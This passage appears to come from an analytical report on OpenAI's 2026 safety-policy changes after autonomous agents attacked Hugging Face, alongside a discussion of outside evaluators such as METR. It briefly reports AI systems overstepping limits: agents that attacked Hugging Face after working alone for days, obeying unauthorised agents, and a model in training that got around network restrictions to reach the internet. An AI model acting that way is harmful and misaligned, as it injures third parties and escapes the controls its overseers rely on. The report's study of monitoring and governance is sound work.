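| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | July | The attack | None known |
| Monitored all use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical cyber capability | Private findings from the monitoring tests |
| Paused some training for two weeks, isolated research systems more strictly and expanded monitoring | Announced 18 August | The attack and Astra | Private findings from the monitoring tests |
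| Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | September | Another breach | None known |
| Agreed to embedded assessments | 16 November | Political pressure and Altman's earlier pledge | Proposals for deeper access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two separate reasons for the August changes, the attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. Yet the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described stronger safeguards "in response to this incident" and to Astra.

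The details help separate the two causes. OpenAI began training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stop safely when a task is impossible, both of which address failures that contributed to the attack. The extra monitoring of Astra began on the day OpenAI decided the model might be Critical, and OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack.

OpenAI would have needed new rules for Astra even without the attack. Its framework committed it to pause development at the Critical threshold, but it had not yet specified its response in detail, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, so OpenAI now needed those details. The attack probably made the rules for research and testing much stricter than they would otherwise have been.

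Public pressure was growing at the same time. On 25 July, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might have broken its own framework. OpenAI had argued in February that certain safeguards against misaligned models applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked alone for days, which weakened that argument. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described growing scrutiny of OpenAI and its rivals. Fortune noted that OpenAI's word "pacing" echoed a public letter from safety experts, but this doesn't show that the letter caused the pause.

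METR and Redwood Research's report on the attack came out on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced its August changes, so its publication can't have caused them. Evaluators may have influenced OpenAI in private. Their monitoring tests had ended on 11 August, and OpenAI acknowledges that the tests helped. OpenAI's posts cite the attack and Astra as reasons for the other August changes.

OpenAI kept changing its rules in the autumn. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. METR's pre-frontier template also calls for a safety case, but other industries have used safety cases for years, so the resemblance is poor evidence of METR's influence. The review process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, relies on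 the company's own advisory group and a board committee rather than the outside approval that METR's template requires.

In October OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* linked the revision to scrutiny after the attack, while OpenAI presented it as part of its alignment work.

Not every reported change made OpenAI look more careful. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July, but OpenAI denied it.

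It is also unclear how well the new safeguards work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor using what it learned from that attack, so this is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different one. On 20 September, a model in training got around the new network restrictions through a configuration error and gained limited internet access, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported. OpenAI responded with the 11-day halt.

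The clearest example of a changed release decision is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back. It attributes such delays to needing "more time to meet our safety standards" and doesn't credit an outside evaluator.

The motives for the November agreements with outside assessors are disputed. ITPro argues that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and points to the White House accord. California had also sued OpenAI that week, with its attorney general citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. He is right that the accord couldn't compel it, but the lawsuit, angry politicians and a rival's more open programme still gave OpenAI strong reasons to bring in outside assessors.

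### Do evaluators lend companies undeserved credibility?

Critics worry that a company can use a respected evaluator's name to make a risky decision look safe. METR shared this concern in 2024, when it asked people not to call its tests audits. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists trust as one of the aims of external testing, alongside checking claims and finding blind spots. That aim is reasonable if the trust extends only to what the outsiders examined.

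With gpt-oss, the timing made this difficult. On the day of the release, OpenAI wrote that it had acted on half of the outside recommendations and that this had strengthened its evaluations. In October, METR stated that it had not judged the merits of the release and complained about the missing criteria. By then anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it, and OpenAI had already benefited from METR's involvement.

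Evaluators reply that without their work, companies' internal evidence would stay private. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on four companies' internal models, and METR's review of Anthropic's research speed is a better example. As thezvi pointed out, the unreleased models in that review made it much less plausible that progress had been a one-time jump with Mythos. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

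According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The investigation changed their minds, so it was probably not a formality. Thezvi wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. But the public had little reason to believe them, since a company that calls its technology extremely powerful is also advertising it.

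This reply is weaker when the company removes the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found most informative. Readers then have to rely on METR's reputation for much of the argument, which is what critics object to. METR did tell readers this, and its main conclusion was unwelcome enough that the report did little to make Anthropic look restrained.

The same review can therefore produce valuable evidence and give a company more credit than it deserves. Companies could reduce this undeserved credit by publishing, on release day, the evaluator's own statement of what it did and didn't examine. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card includes METR's own statement of what the tests could not establish. OpenAI could have printed a similar statement from METR in the gpt-oss model card, along with the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met.
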